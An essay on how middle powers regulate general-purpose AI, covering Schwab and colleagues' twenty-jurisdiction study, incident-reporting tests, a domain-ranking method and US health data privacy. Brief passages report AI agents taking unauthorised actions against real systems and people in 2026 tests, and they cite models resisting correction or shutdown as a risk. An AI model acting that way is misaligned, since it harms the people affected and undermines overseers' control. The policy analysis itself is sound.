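Under the first edition of Japan's government guidelines for generative AI, from May 2025, a chief AI officer in each ministry wrote rules for its staff, and a government-wide board advised on projects likely to be high-risk. The OECD says officials judged the risk by who would use the system and for what work, whether it would handle personal or confidential data, and how far staff would check its output. The revision strengthened oversight and added procedures for high-risk projects, according to CADE's *Japan updates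 government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026).

Suppliers have to satisfy a checklist. Hamamoto (2026), who writes for a Japanese company's blog, counts 33 requirements, 20 of them baseline. The ministry verifies the system before release and again after any major update to the model. It can do the second check only if it hears about the update, so suppliers have a reason to ask the developer for notice. The requirements are the same wherever the model was built, and Schwab and colleagues found no purchasing rule favouring domestic suppliers in any of the places they studied.

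The guideline is not legally enforceable. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". This is one person's account, and it may not apply to an American developer for which the Japanese government is a minor customer.

### How common these methods are

The fullest evidence on how governments outside the United States and China regulate general-purpose AI comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. They examined the EU and nineteen middle powers, ranging from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They found 101 official texts that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that address risks specific to it. These texts, which they call "instruments", include statutes, guidance, strategies and bills.

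The researchers then divided the instruments into provisions, usually one for each section of a text. They kept the provisions that dealt with at least one of four subjects:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating AI or verifying claims about it
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

This produced 382 provisions. The researchers also recorded 205 absences, because a blank in an ordinary list of laws may mean either that no rule exists or that nobody looked for one. They marked a subject as "confirmed absent" only if they had searched every type of official source for that jurisdiction with a fixed set of terms, and an outside expert had reviewed the results without identifying an instrument they had missed. If they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. They acknowledge that a better-resourced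 search could still find a rule where they had confirmed an absence.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. By the study's count, ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. This slightly overstates the gap, because the ten include France and Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies directly.

Governments have mostly given AI responsibilities to existing bodies. The instruments name 144 public bodies, and about four in five existed before they had a role in AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Twenty-five instruments cover a single sector, and they contain 97 provisions, about a quarter of the total. Finance has the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12.

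All five financial instruments are guidance, but 15 of their 21 provisions count as "enforceable soft law", meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. India's instrument contributes none of the 15, because an advisory committee wrote it and the supervisor has not adopted it as an instruction. A government that copies the wording of another country's guidance will therefore get little from it unless a regulator with enforcement powers issues it.

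The study records what the texts require but cannot show whether firms comply or regulators follow up. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. They took some of their categories from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They also left out defence and national security. Counting provisions measures how much a government has written, which is a poor guide to how strict its rules are.

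An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, including some from machine-translated texts, and a researcher checked each one. The provision records are available only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check the coding.

### A four-part test for incident reporting

Schwab and colleagues check whether a duty to report serious incidents specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and the consequence for failing to send it. They argue that a duty lacking any of these cannot be enforced in practice. A rule from Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, has all four, while the version of the South Korean financial guidelines they coded, from January 2026, has two.

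| | Brazil's rule for courts | South Korea's guidelines for financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Another public body | The financial supervisor |
| Trigger | An adverse event involving generative AI in the courts | An AI incident that has become, or may become, a threat to the financial system |
| Deadline | 72 hours | "Immediately", with no fixed period |
| Consequence | Corrective measures | None |

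Brazil's rule is complete but narrow. It covers only the courts' own use of AI, so one part of the state reports to another and no developer has to report anything. Its legal status is uncertain, since the researchers treat it as binding in their analysis but list it as soft law in their references. Anyone who wants to copy the rule should check its status first.

South Korea's guidelines are better in one respect. They ask firms to report incidents they fear may happen, while most rules apply only after harm has occurred.

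Of the 27 reporting provisions the researchers found, only three pass the test by combining a fixed deadline with a consequence, and two of those are EU law. Nineteen state no consequence. The EU's separate duty on providers of the riskiest general-purpose models narrowly fails because it requires a report "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days.

The fourth part of the test is open to dispute. India's national guidelines propose an incident database with no threat of punishment, and an expert committee at its central bank wants a tolerant approach so that firms disclose problems early. A regulator that mainly wants to learn what is going wrong may get more reports this way. It could still punish firms that hide incidents, which would give them a reason to report without penalizing them for every problem they admit.

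### Failures that trigger no duty

Existing reporting duties do not always cover serious AI failures. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to summarise loan applications. After an update, the model starts to understate the incomes of self-employed people, and the bank wrongly turns many of them down. The bank has nothing to report under the rules on data breaches, outages or money laundering, because no personal data has leaked, no system has gone down and no transaction looks suspicious.

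In the UAE, the bank might find the fault because it should test for bias after a major change to the model. It should also tell its own board about AI incidents. But Schwab and colleagues found no duty there to report serious ones to a public authority, so the central bank might learn of the problem only at its next inspection.

A fault in an AI model is harder to see if ten banks use the model and each notices a few odd refusals. Every reporting duty in the study requires an organisation to report only on its own model or service, and none of the twenty jurisdictions has a body whose job is to compare reports across models and firms. Some financial rules already require firms to group ordinary computer incidents by their underlying cause. A supervisor could do the same for AI incidents by asking each bank which model was involved.

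A regulator can also widen the range of events that must be reported, as Israel did for suspected fraud. India added attacks that use AI to the events that organisations must report to its national computer emergency team within six hours. The bank could be required to report any model error that changes decisions about more than a set number of customers.

Other limits on existing regulators are harder to remove. A financial supervisor has power over the firms it licenses, which usually don't include frontier AI developers. Only four of the 97 provisions in sectoral instruments cover evaluation of the general-purpose model itself (three in Singapore and one in Britain), and none is enforceable.

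Guidance is also easy to withdraw, and no legislature has voted on it. A Chilean expert interviewed for the study accepted that this is undemocratic but thought that specialised regulators keep up with technology better than lawmakers do. The expert cited a recommendation from Chile's consumer agency. Companies resisted it at first, but chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

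### Evaluation institutes that cannot act on their results

Britain's AI Security Institute is an evaluation institute, a public body that tests advanced models. It measures what a model can do, tries to defeat its safeguards, and measures "human uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. If it found that a model gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and publish its findings. But it could not delay the model's release or order the developer to fix it, because it has no statutory mandate.

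Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, can act on what it finds. Governments set up the others to measure and advise, and put off deciding what developers would have to do about the results. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these bodies lack authority more than technical skill.

Even an institute with new powers would often lack a standard to apply. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but most of those that name a type of test do not state what result would count as a failure. Ninety allow organisations to assess themselves. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those, in the EU and South Korea, require a model's developer to evaluate it. (The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does this, which contradicts its own account of South Korea's law.)

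Giving an institute the power to block models could also reduce its access to them. Developers submit models voluntarily, and some would probably stop if a bad result could keep a model off the market. The government would then have to compel those developers to submit models, which few middle powers could do.

A cheaper solution is to connect the institute to regulators that already have powers. It could send a worrying result about a model to the banking supervisor, which could tell banks to suspend the model. The UAE's central bank already expects its banks to be able to suspend models they use.

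A country with no institute could share its incident records with the EU's AI Office, which has power over developers. The study suggests this too, but warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda. The Office would also have no obligation to treat a small country's problem as urgent.

### Whether to govern deployment or models

Almost everything these regulators can do concerns deployment. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht advises middle powers to concentrate on deployment and gives political reasons. He argues that foreign rules for technology companies worked best when mid-level officials could settle them quietly, but that AI is now too prominent for that. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can also ask Washington for help. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool, but doubts that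 it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort.

Leicht also thinks middle powers are neglecting urgent work at home. Criminals with AI may target rich countries whose governments have prepared least. If AI takes over much of a country's work, income will move from its workers to American companies that it cannot tax. But *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

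The main objection is that the gravest risks come from the models themselves, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or resisting correction or shutdown. Rules for banks and hospitals do not bind a criminal who uses the same model, nor do they cover what happens before a model is deployed.

In July 2026 the British institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The agents were not in use at any bank or hospital, so rules about deployment could not have prevented these events.

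The study's prohibitions have the same gap. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. A public body can test a model for a dangerous capability before release, but it can punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it.

Leicht partly answers the objection. He expects governments that cannot regulate the models to pay for defences against misuse, much as South Korea's regulator made it easier for banks to fix their software. Better defences would help against criminals, but less against a model its own developer could not control.

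He does not think good deployment is enough to keep a country independent either. In an interview with Tom Reed, he proposed that allied middle powers build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone may spend in 2026, but the plan would require more cooperation than these countries have shown so far.

His case against regulating models is strongest for rules that would burden developers heavily, and weaker for small requests, such as asking for copies of EU paperwork. His warning about wasted effort is also aimed mainly at AI safety advocates, who have few staff and a reputation to protect, and so risk much more than a ministry that asks for a copy.

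Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of middle powers' AI rules concern deployment. An official with little leverage should start there too, because existing regulators can act immediately. The official can also pursue inexpensive measures that apply to the models themselves, but no one should assume that a model is safe because a bank using it is well supervised.

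## Choosing which domains to regulate first

A small government cannot expect all its regulators to take on AI at once. It may have only a dozen officials who understand the technology, and every new rule needs people to draft it, explain it and check that firms obey. The government therefore has to rank domains, meaning fields it can regulate as a unit, such as health data or banking.

Before ranking domains, a government can set aside problems that do not need AI-specific rules. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, sorts 28 common concerns by the kind of policy each one needs. It recommends AI-specific regulation for only four: government surveillance, harmful decisions, fraud and safety risks. For breaches of personal data it prefers a general law, since such breaches were common long before chatbots. A country without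 a basic privacy law should probably pass one before it writes rules for medical AI.

### Six tests

The official can score each remaining domain on six tests, giving 2 points for a clear yes, 1 for a partial yes and 0 for a no:

1. Existing legal authority: can a regulator act now, under a law already in force?
2. Point of control: does a product or company have to pass a gate that the government guards, such as a licence or a safety approval?
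3. Recognised harm: does the law already treat the harm as a wrong?
4. Measurable outcomes: can the government count the harm before and after a rule takes effect?
5. Reversibility: once the government sees that a rule is wrong, can it stop the damage?
6. Later use: will the work leave behind skills or institutions that help with frontier models?

The fifth test matters more for AI than for technologies that change more slowly. AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, part of a long-running Stanford study, warns that rules are hard to adapt once a government has codified them. A government can improve a domain's score by planning to revise its rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests reviewing new incident-reporting requirements about every six months at first.

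### Scores for an invented country

Marenia has a general privacy law, an agency that approves vehicles and a banking supervisor. Its officials are comparing four domains they could regulate first. The scores below are illustrative, and another official could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Test | Health data | Automated vehicles | AI in banking | Training of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
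| Legal authority | 2: privacy law covers patient records | 1: the agency approves cars, but traffic law assumes a human driver | 2: the supervisor can already question and punish banks | 0: no Marenian law covers training |
| Point of control | 1: the health service controls its contracts, but copies of records travel | 2: no car may use the road without approval | 2: no bank may operate without a licence | 0: training happens abroad |
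| Recognised harm | 2: breach of confidence | 2: death and injury | 2: fraud and unfair refusal of credit | 1: the law punishes an attack, but not a model's ability to assist one |
| Measurable outcomes | 1: hospitals can count known leaks, but much misuse stays hidden | 2: police can count crashes, and operators can count kilometres | 1: banks can count refusals, but cannot easily tell which were wrong | 1: tests exist, but predict behaviour in use poorly |
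| Reversibility | 1: the ministry can relax a strict rule, but cannot recall a leaked record | 2: the agency can suspend a permit and stop the cars | 2: the supervisor can withdraw guidance, and banks can reopen refused applications | 0: nobody can recall a downloaded model, and a developer that leaves may not return |
| Later use | 1: staff learn to check what data went into a model | 1: staff learn to investigate failures in a system that learned from data | 2: banks use general-purpose models, so staff learn to audit the suppliers | 2: the work concerns frontier models directly |
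| Total | 8 | 10 | 11 | 4 |

Banking leads automated vehicles by only one point, which is too small a margin to rank it first with confidence. The two would tie if banking's score for later use fell to 1. Training frontier models scores much lower than either, and no plausible change to one or two scores would close that gap.

The official should also check that the domain exists locally. If no company plans to run automated vehicles in Marenia, a rule for them can wait, even if that domain scores well.

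### Doubling the weight of severity

None of the six tests measures how bad the harm could be. The official can add a seventh test that gives 2 points if the worst realistic outcome could kill thousands of people, 1 if it would seriously hurt individuals, and 0 if it would only be a nuisance. Severity then counts double.

Frontier models score 2, because one could help somebody make a biological weapon. The other three domains score 1. A leaked diagnosis can lead to someone losing a job, an automated car can kill a pedestrian, and a faulty credit model can keep a family from getting a home. Banking might deserve a higher score if many banks relied on the same faulty model.

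| Domain | Six tests | Severity, doubled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in banking | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Automated vehicles | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Health data | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Training of frontier models | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The order stays the same. If severity has a weight of *w*, frontier models score 4 + 2*w* and banking scores 11 + *w*, so frontier models rank first only when *w* is greater than 7. They rank above health data when *w* is greater than 4 and above automated vehicles when it is greater than 6.

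A government that hosts developers would score frontier models differently. In California, Senate Bill 53 provides legal authority (2) and names catastrophic risk as a concern (2). The state can reach developers' offices, although they need no licence to train a model (1). If the other scores stay as they are in Marenia, frontier models rise to 8 on the six tests and 12 with severity, level with automated vehicles. Even so, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that some members of the public wanted rules for particular uses, especially in domains with critical risks, while others doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

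### Why health data and automated vehicles keep appearing

Health data and automated vehicles were standard examples in AI policy years before chatbots became popular. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI that used automated vehicles as its example of a technology that called for adapting existing regulation, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most people who sent the White House comments thought that, with some adaptation, existing regulators could cope, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). President Obama discussed both subjects in an interview with *Wired* that year. Boston magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT's Joi Ito for Wired* quotes him asking who should set the rules for a car that must hit either a pedestrian or a wall. He also talked about gathering enough data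 for precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient.

One attraction of starting with automated vehicles and medical AI was that both promised a large benefit alongside a familiar harm. Bowser, Sloan and colleagues (2017) made automated vehicles the policy case study in *Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Wilson Center. They cited about 37,000 transport deaths in the United States in 2015, 95 per cent of them on the roads, and hoped that automated vehicles would reduce the number by preventing crashes caused by drunk or distracted drivers. They also expected AI to improve medicine, but warned that an algorithm could link scattered records to infer that someone has a chronic illness, and that an insurer or a bank might then turn that person away.

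Both fields also had agencies with the authority to act. In the United States, as AI100 explains, the Department of Transportation handles automated vehicles and the Food and Drug Administration handles many medical products. By 2020, 24 countries had laws that let automated vehicles operate in limited settings. Autonomous weapons are arguably more serious, but only 13 countries had discussed legislation on them, and only Belgium had passed any.

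The examples also suited the AI of the time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, list data privacy and self-driving car accidents among the usual "near-term" concerns, and observe that such concerns tend to be concrete, fairly well understood and tied to specialised systems. Since nobody in 2016 chose the examples with today's general-purpose models in mind, their prominence is weak evidence that they should come first now. Health data, however, has become important in a new way because hospitals can feed patient records to general-purpose models.

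### Does the procedure favour easy problems over dangerous ones?

Domains score higher on most of the six tests if they are easy to regulate. A government that follows the tests could spend ten years perfecting its vehicle permits while a far greater danger grows in another domain. Adding severity only partly corrects this, because on a scale from 0 to 2 a catastrophe counts for only twice as much as a fatal crash.

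Suppose vehicle rules would save five lives a year in Marenia, or fifty over ten years. Suppose the same effort, spent on frontier models, would have one chance in 10,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill a million Marenians. The work on frontier models would save a hundred lives on average, twice as many as the vehicle rules. An official who accepted these figures should work on frontier models, even though the work would almost certainly achieve nothing.

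But the answer depends entirely on Marenia's assumed 1-in-10,000 chance of making the difference, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the chance were one in a million, the average would fall to one life. The lower figure may be more accurate for a country that cannot inspect a developer or delay a release.

The objection is right that a low score should not mean neglect, but that doesn't mean Marenia should try to license training runs in California. The official can reserve a fixed share of the staff for frontier models, perhaps two posts in twelve, and assign the rest by ranking the other domains. The two specialists would make modest requests, such as asking developers for copies of their EU paperwork. That request needs no new power and is easy to drop if it proves useless, so it would score much better than "the training of frontier models" as a whole.

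Early rules can also leave room for later ones. In notes called *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks* (TAI stands for transformative AI), a British policy professional at first wanted governments to formally recognise extreme risks. By 2022 the author thought this unnecessary, as long as the categories that governments write into rules for today's problems do not obstruct a response to worse ones.

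### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers have disagreed for years about which dangers of AI deserve attention. One group has concentrated on harms such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy, and another on the risk that much more capable AI escapes human control or helps cause a catastrophe. Members of the first group have called the second group's concerns a distraction, while some in the second think those concerns matter far more than any others.

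Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. The research directions and collaborations that form now could affect what happens later, so people worried about the distant future should care about present policy. Those worried about the present can use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. This gives officials a reason to consider what each early rule will lead to, but it doesn't help them choose between two rules when they can fund only one.

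Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the labels themselves. They find four separate questions hidden in "near-term" and "long-term":

- Capabilities: does the concern involve today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

The answers can differ. If a hospital leaks a patient's genetic data today, the cause is current technology, but the leak could affect the patient's children decades later. The unauthorised actions that AI agents took in tests in 2026 involved existing models and real systems, although many people would classify an AI that exceeds its instructions as a "long-term" problem.

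The labels can also lead opponents to argue about different questions without noticing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was over how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today. Marenia's officials could have the same argument about their severity scores, and they would save time by asking which of the four questions they disagree on.

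Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way to act without resolving such disputes. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks intractable. In AI, they think both camps could support measures against disinformation or limits on military uses.

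A patients' group in Marenia might want hospitals to report AI incidents because wrong doses hurt people, while a researcher who fears catastrophe might want the same reports because they could reveal a fault in a frontier model. Both can support a 72-hour reporting deadline even if they disagree about which danger is worse.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements may break down when circumstances change and can cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. Vague wording is another danger, because a pledge that developers will behave responsibly hides the disagreement and changes nothing. A certification scheme with named safety tests gives people something definite to support. The method also works best for measures that both camps already like, so it cannot help Marenia decide how to divide twelve posts between vehicles and frontier models.

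These three papers appeared between 2019 and 2021, when the most dangerous systems seemed further away. Frontier models can now carry out much of a simulated cyberattack, so some "long-term" concerns have become current, which further weakens the case for treating the two groups as rivals.

There is also little evidence that talk of catastrophe drives out concern for present harms. In three online experiments described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but they remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about politics,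 citing the deepfake laws that California passed during the debate about extinction. A ministry's staff time is harder to divide than public concern, however, because an expert who spends a year on vehicle permits cannot spend that year testing frontier models.

### Do rules in one domain build wider capacity?

The sixth test assumes that a regulator who learns to handle AI in banks or cars will be better prepared for frontier models. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The best evidence would come from comparing similar governments that did and did not regulate a domain early, to see which later coped better with frontier models. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues comes closest, but it was designed to answer a different question and recorded the rules at only one point in time.

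The survey's findings give the assumption little support. Of the two jurisdictions that legally require developers to evaluate their models, South Korea has AI rules for a particular sector and the EU has none in the survey. South Korea's law on developers also dates from 2025, a year before the financial guidelines in the survey, whereas the assumption predicts that sector rules come first. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Its expertise in testing frontier models is concentrated in an institute created for that purpose.

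Some practices from older domains look worth borrowing. Financial regulators make firms set "impact tolerances", or limits on how much disruption a service can suffer. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any AI rule. US aviation officials run drone test sites that, according to AI100, send data and incident reports directly to the agency that writes the rules. CSET wants agencies with such experience to try out AI incident reporting before Congress makes it compulsory. These examples show that regulators can learn about their own field, but not that the knowledge reaches officials in another one.

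Some skills learned in regulating one domain could transfer to regulating frontier AI better than others. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that regulators of frontier AI need to forecast how the technology might change, and need evaluations that still work if it changes unexpectedly. A banking supervisor's staff would learn to trace a fault to a supplier and compare incidents across firms, which would be useful, but not how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

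Regulating some domains early could leave fewer experts to oversee frontier models. Governments already struggle to recruit AI experts because of fixed pay scales and slow hiring, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. If Marenia's banking supervisor hires three of the country's few specialists, a future evaluation institute will have fewer to choose from. The government could limit this problem by lending staff between agencies and requiring all agencies to use the same format for incident reports, so that officials who study models can use a report of a fault found at a bank.

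Since the benefit is uncertain, Marenia's officials can rescore the domains without it. If they give banking, automated vehicles and health data no points for later use but leave frontier models with 2, the totals including severity are 11, 11, 9 and 8. Frontier models are still last, but now only one point behind health data. The scores therefore still favor starting with banking or vehicles, even if regulators in those domains learn nothing that helps with frontier models.

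## Writing rules for health data privacy

Health data scored below banking and automated vehicles in Marenia's ranking, partly because records are copied and shared, and no ministry can recall a copy that has leaked. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects a diagnosis in a hospital's files, but usually not a copy that the patient sends to a chatbot.

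This gap exists because HIPAA regulates certain holders of health data rather than the data itself. It applies only to "covered entities" and their "business associates", as Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* explains. Covered entities are health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process medical bills. Business associates are companies that handle health records for covered entities.

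### One record, from hospital to chatbot

Suppose a woman in California leaves hospital with a discharge summary that lists her diabetes, her antidepressants and her mother's breast cancer. She finds the summary hard to follow, so she sends it to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions.

| Who holds the record | Does HIPAA apply? | Other rules that matter |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes, as a covered entity | California's medical confidentiality law |
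| The software company that drafts summaries for the hospital | Yes, as a business associate | Its contract with the hospital |
| The hospital, when she asks it to send a copy to an app | Yes, and it must send the copy if it readily can | Federal rules against "information blocking" |
| OpenAI, once the copy arrives | No | Consumer protection law, a federal breach rule, state privacy laws and OpenAI's own policy |
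| A data broker, if some other app sold it a copy | No | State laws, including California's on deletion |

The hospital's own copy stays under HIPAA. If OpenAI sold the hospital an AI service as a business associate, HIPAA would apply to that service too, so one developer can hold the same diagnosis under two sets of rules.

The rules outside HIPAA also depend on where the patient lives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* lists some that could apply to a chatbot, including a Washington State law on consumer health data and Texas laws on genetic data. California's confidentiality law treats some software that stores medical information for patients as a health care provider, so it may cover ChatGPT Health.

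A federal rule of November 2026 makes it easier for patients to send their records to places HIPAA does not cover. Hospitals will have to answer a records request within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. They must also supply a free electronic copy through a "personal health application" where they readily can (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). The term covers apps that serve the consumer and that no covered entity or business associate manages (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*), so HIPAA usually does not apply to them.

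*Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, confirms that the rule takes effect on 19 January 2027. Hospitals have until 19 July to comply. The health department has postponed separate changes to HIPAA's security requirements until July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that only the less controversial ones will be kept.

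### ChatGPT Health and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and opened it to all US users in July. It can draw on hospital records, fitness trackers and wellness apps. By OpenAI's count, 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT health questions every week. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity released similar products by late March.

OpenAI's launch announcement described a separate space within ChatGPT for health conversations, files and memories. The company said that it stores these apart from other chats, adds purpose-built encryption, and does not use conversations in the space to train its foundation models. Users can disconnect their records and delete saved memories. OpenAI also said that the product should support medical care, not replace it.

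Privacy campaigners objected within a day. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the loss of HIPAA protection dangerous and warned that ChatGPT "can change the terms of its service at any time" (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). Her claim that OpenAI could ultimately do what it wanted with the data goes too far, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can punish a company for breaking a published promise. The FTC has long objected when companies apply a weaker policy to data they collected under a stronger one. But nothing obliges OpenAI to offer future users the same terms.

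*The health AI agent rush*, by the law professor Christakis, compares all five products and criticizes them in more detail. Every provider promised not to train on health data and to keep it apart from other data, but Christakis points out that a promise about "foundation models" may still allow product analytics or quality improvement. Amazon says that it trains on "abstracted patterns" without identifying details. Four of the five companies are vague or silent about which employees can read the conversations. None encrypts the conversations in a way that prevents the company itself from reading them, so a court could order it to hand them over. A court has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ordinary ChatGPT logs in a copyright case.

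Even so, Christakis does not want governments to block these products. An assistant that does not know a patient's allergies or medicines can give harmful advice, so connecting records may make the answers safer. He objects that outsiders cannot verify the safeguards.

### Five choices for a rule-writer

A government that wants to close the gap has five main options, and it can combine them. American and European lawmakers have tried versions of each.

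| Choice | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the law to apps | Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S.3097) | Bill; a Senate committee approved it in July |
| Restrict sale and sharing | FTC orders against GoodRx and BetterHelp | In force for those companies |
| Require consent | Written authorisation under S.3097 | Bill |
| Limit use for training | AI rules under S.3097; permits under the European Health Data Space | Bill; law in force, but most duties apply from 2029 |
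| Demand deletion | California's Delete Act | In force; brokers began processing requests in August |

#### Extending the law to apps

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced S.3097 in November 2025 to cover health data that HIPAA misses, such as data from wearables. The Senate health committee rewrote the bill and approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026. The official record dates the committee's report to 4 August (U.S. Senate, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026). The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

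Passing the bill would not protect anyone immediately. According to the text quoted in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the health-data software company Sahha, the health department would have 18 months to write the main rules, which would have to give protection "at least commensurate with" HIPAA's. The bill sets the subjects of those rules, including security, permitted uses and breach notices, but leaves most of the substance to the department.

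The committee also removed the bill's simplest protections. The earlier version, summarized in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, would have required any company that received records at a patient's request to tell the patient that HIPAA no longer protected those records. Another clause required a similar warning before an app began generating wellness data such as step counts. Many people would have clicked past these warnings, but they would have cost developers little, and patients would have seen them when making their choice.

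An older rule, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, already applies to many apps. It requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users and the FTC about a breach. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) argued that an app is covered if it can draw information from several sources, and that sharing health data without the user's permission counts as a breach. The FTC admitted in the statement that it had never enforced the rule, which was then more than ten years old.

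The FTC wrote this reading into the rule itself in 2024. It has since withdrawn the 2021 statement, and *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that the newer rule supersedes that statement. The duty therefore still applies, and ChatGPT Health appears to fall under it because it combines hospital records with data from wearables. The rule also meets all four parts of the reporting test, since it specifies who must be notified, what triggers the notice, a maximum delay of 60 days, and civil penalties for violations.

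#### Restricting sale and requiring consent

The FTC first enforced the breach rule in February 2023, against GoodRx, a company that helps people find cheaper prescriptions. GoodRx had promised to keep health information private, but the FTC alleged that it uploaded to Facebook the contact details of users who had bought particular medicines, such as heart disease drugs, so it could show them advertisements. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty, about 0.2 per cent of its 2022 revenue. A company weighing only that fine might well have ignored the rule, but the order also banned GoodRx from sharing health data for advertising, which probably mattered more.

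A month later the FTC announced a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had given advertisers data revealing that people had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds. The FTC's complaint relied on the agency's general power over unfair and deceptive practices, although people often describe this as another breach-rule case. That power is wider because it doesn't depend on whether an app counts as a health record. The FTC and several states used consumer protection law again in July 2026, against the telehealth company Hims & Hers.

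A rule that bans only "sale" may miss companies like these, which share data to improve their own advertising. S.3097 is broader and would require written authorisation for any sale, licence, transfer or marketing of health information, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Patients could later revoke that authorisation. The bill would also stop companies from giving the data to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. In June, other members of Congress proposed banning outright the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*).

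Consent is weak protection when people are ill and want an answer quickly. One person also cannot consent for everyone in a record. The Californian patient can agree to share her own diagnosis, but her mother, whose diagnosis is also in the record, never agreed. A ban protects both of them, but it also forbids some uses that a well-informed patient might have welcomed.

Neither approach prevents a company from exploiting the data internally. Amazon can guide a user of its health assistant towards its own clinics and pharmacy without selling the user's data. A rule-writer who objects to this has to restrict what the company can use the data for.

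#### Limiting use for training

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard generally limits an organisation to the health information it needs for its purpose. S.3097 would give the health department one year to write binding rules on how this standard applies to AI. The rules would cover information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. The word "operate" could matter most to chatbots, since rules on operating a model might limit how much of a patient's history a company may give it to answer one question.

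Ordinary privacy laws could have a similar effect. Several new ones let a company process personal data only when necessary for the service the customer requested. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that, read strictly, these laws might forbid training on health data regardless of the company's policy. A looser reading would treat training as part of improving the service. Legislators could settle the question by addressing training explicitly in the law and defining it to include fine-tuning, product testing and the use of patterns extracted from records.

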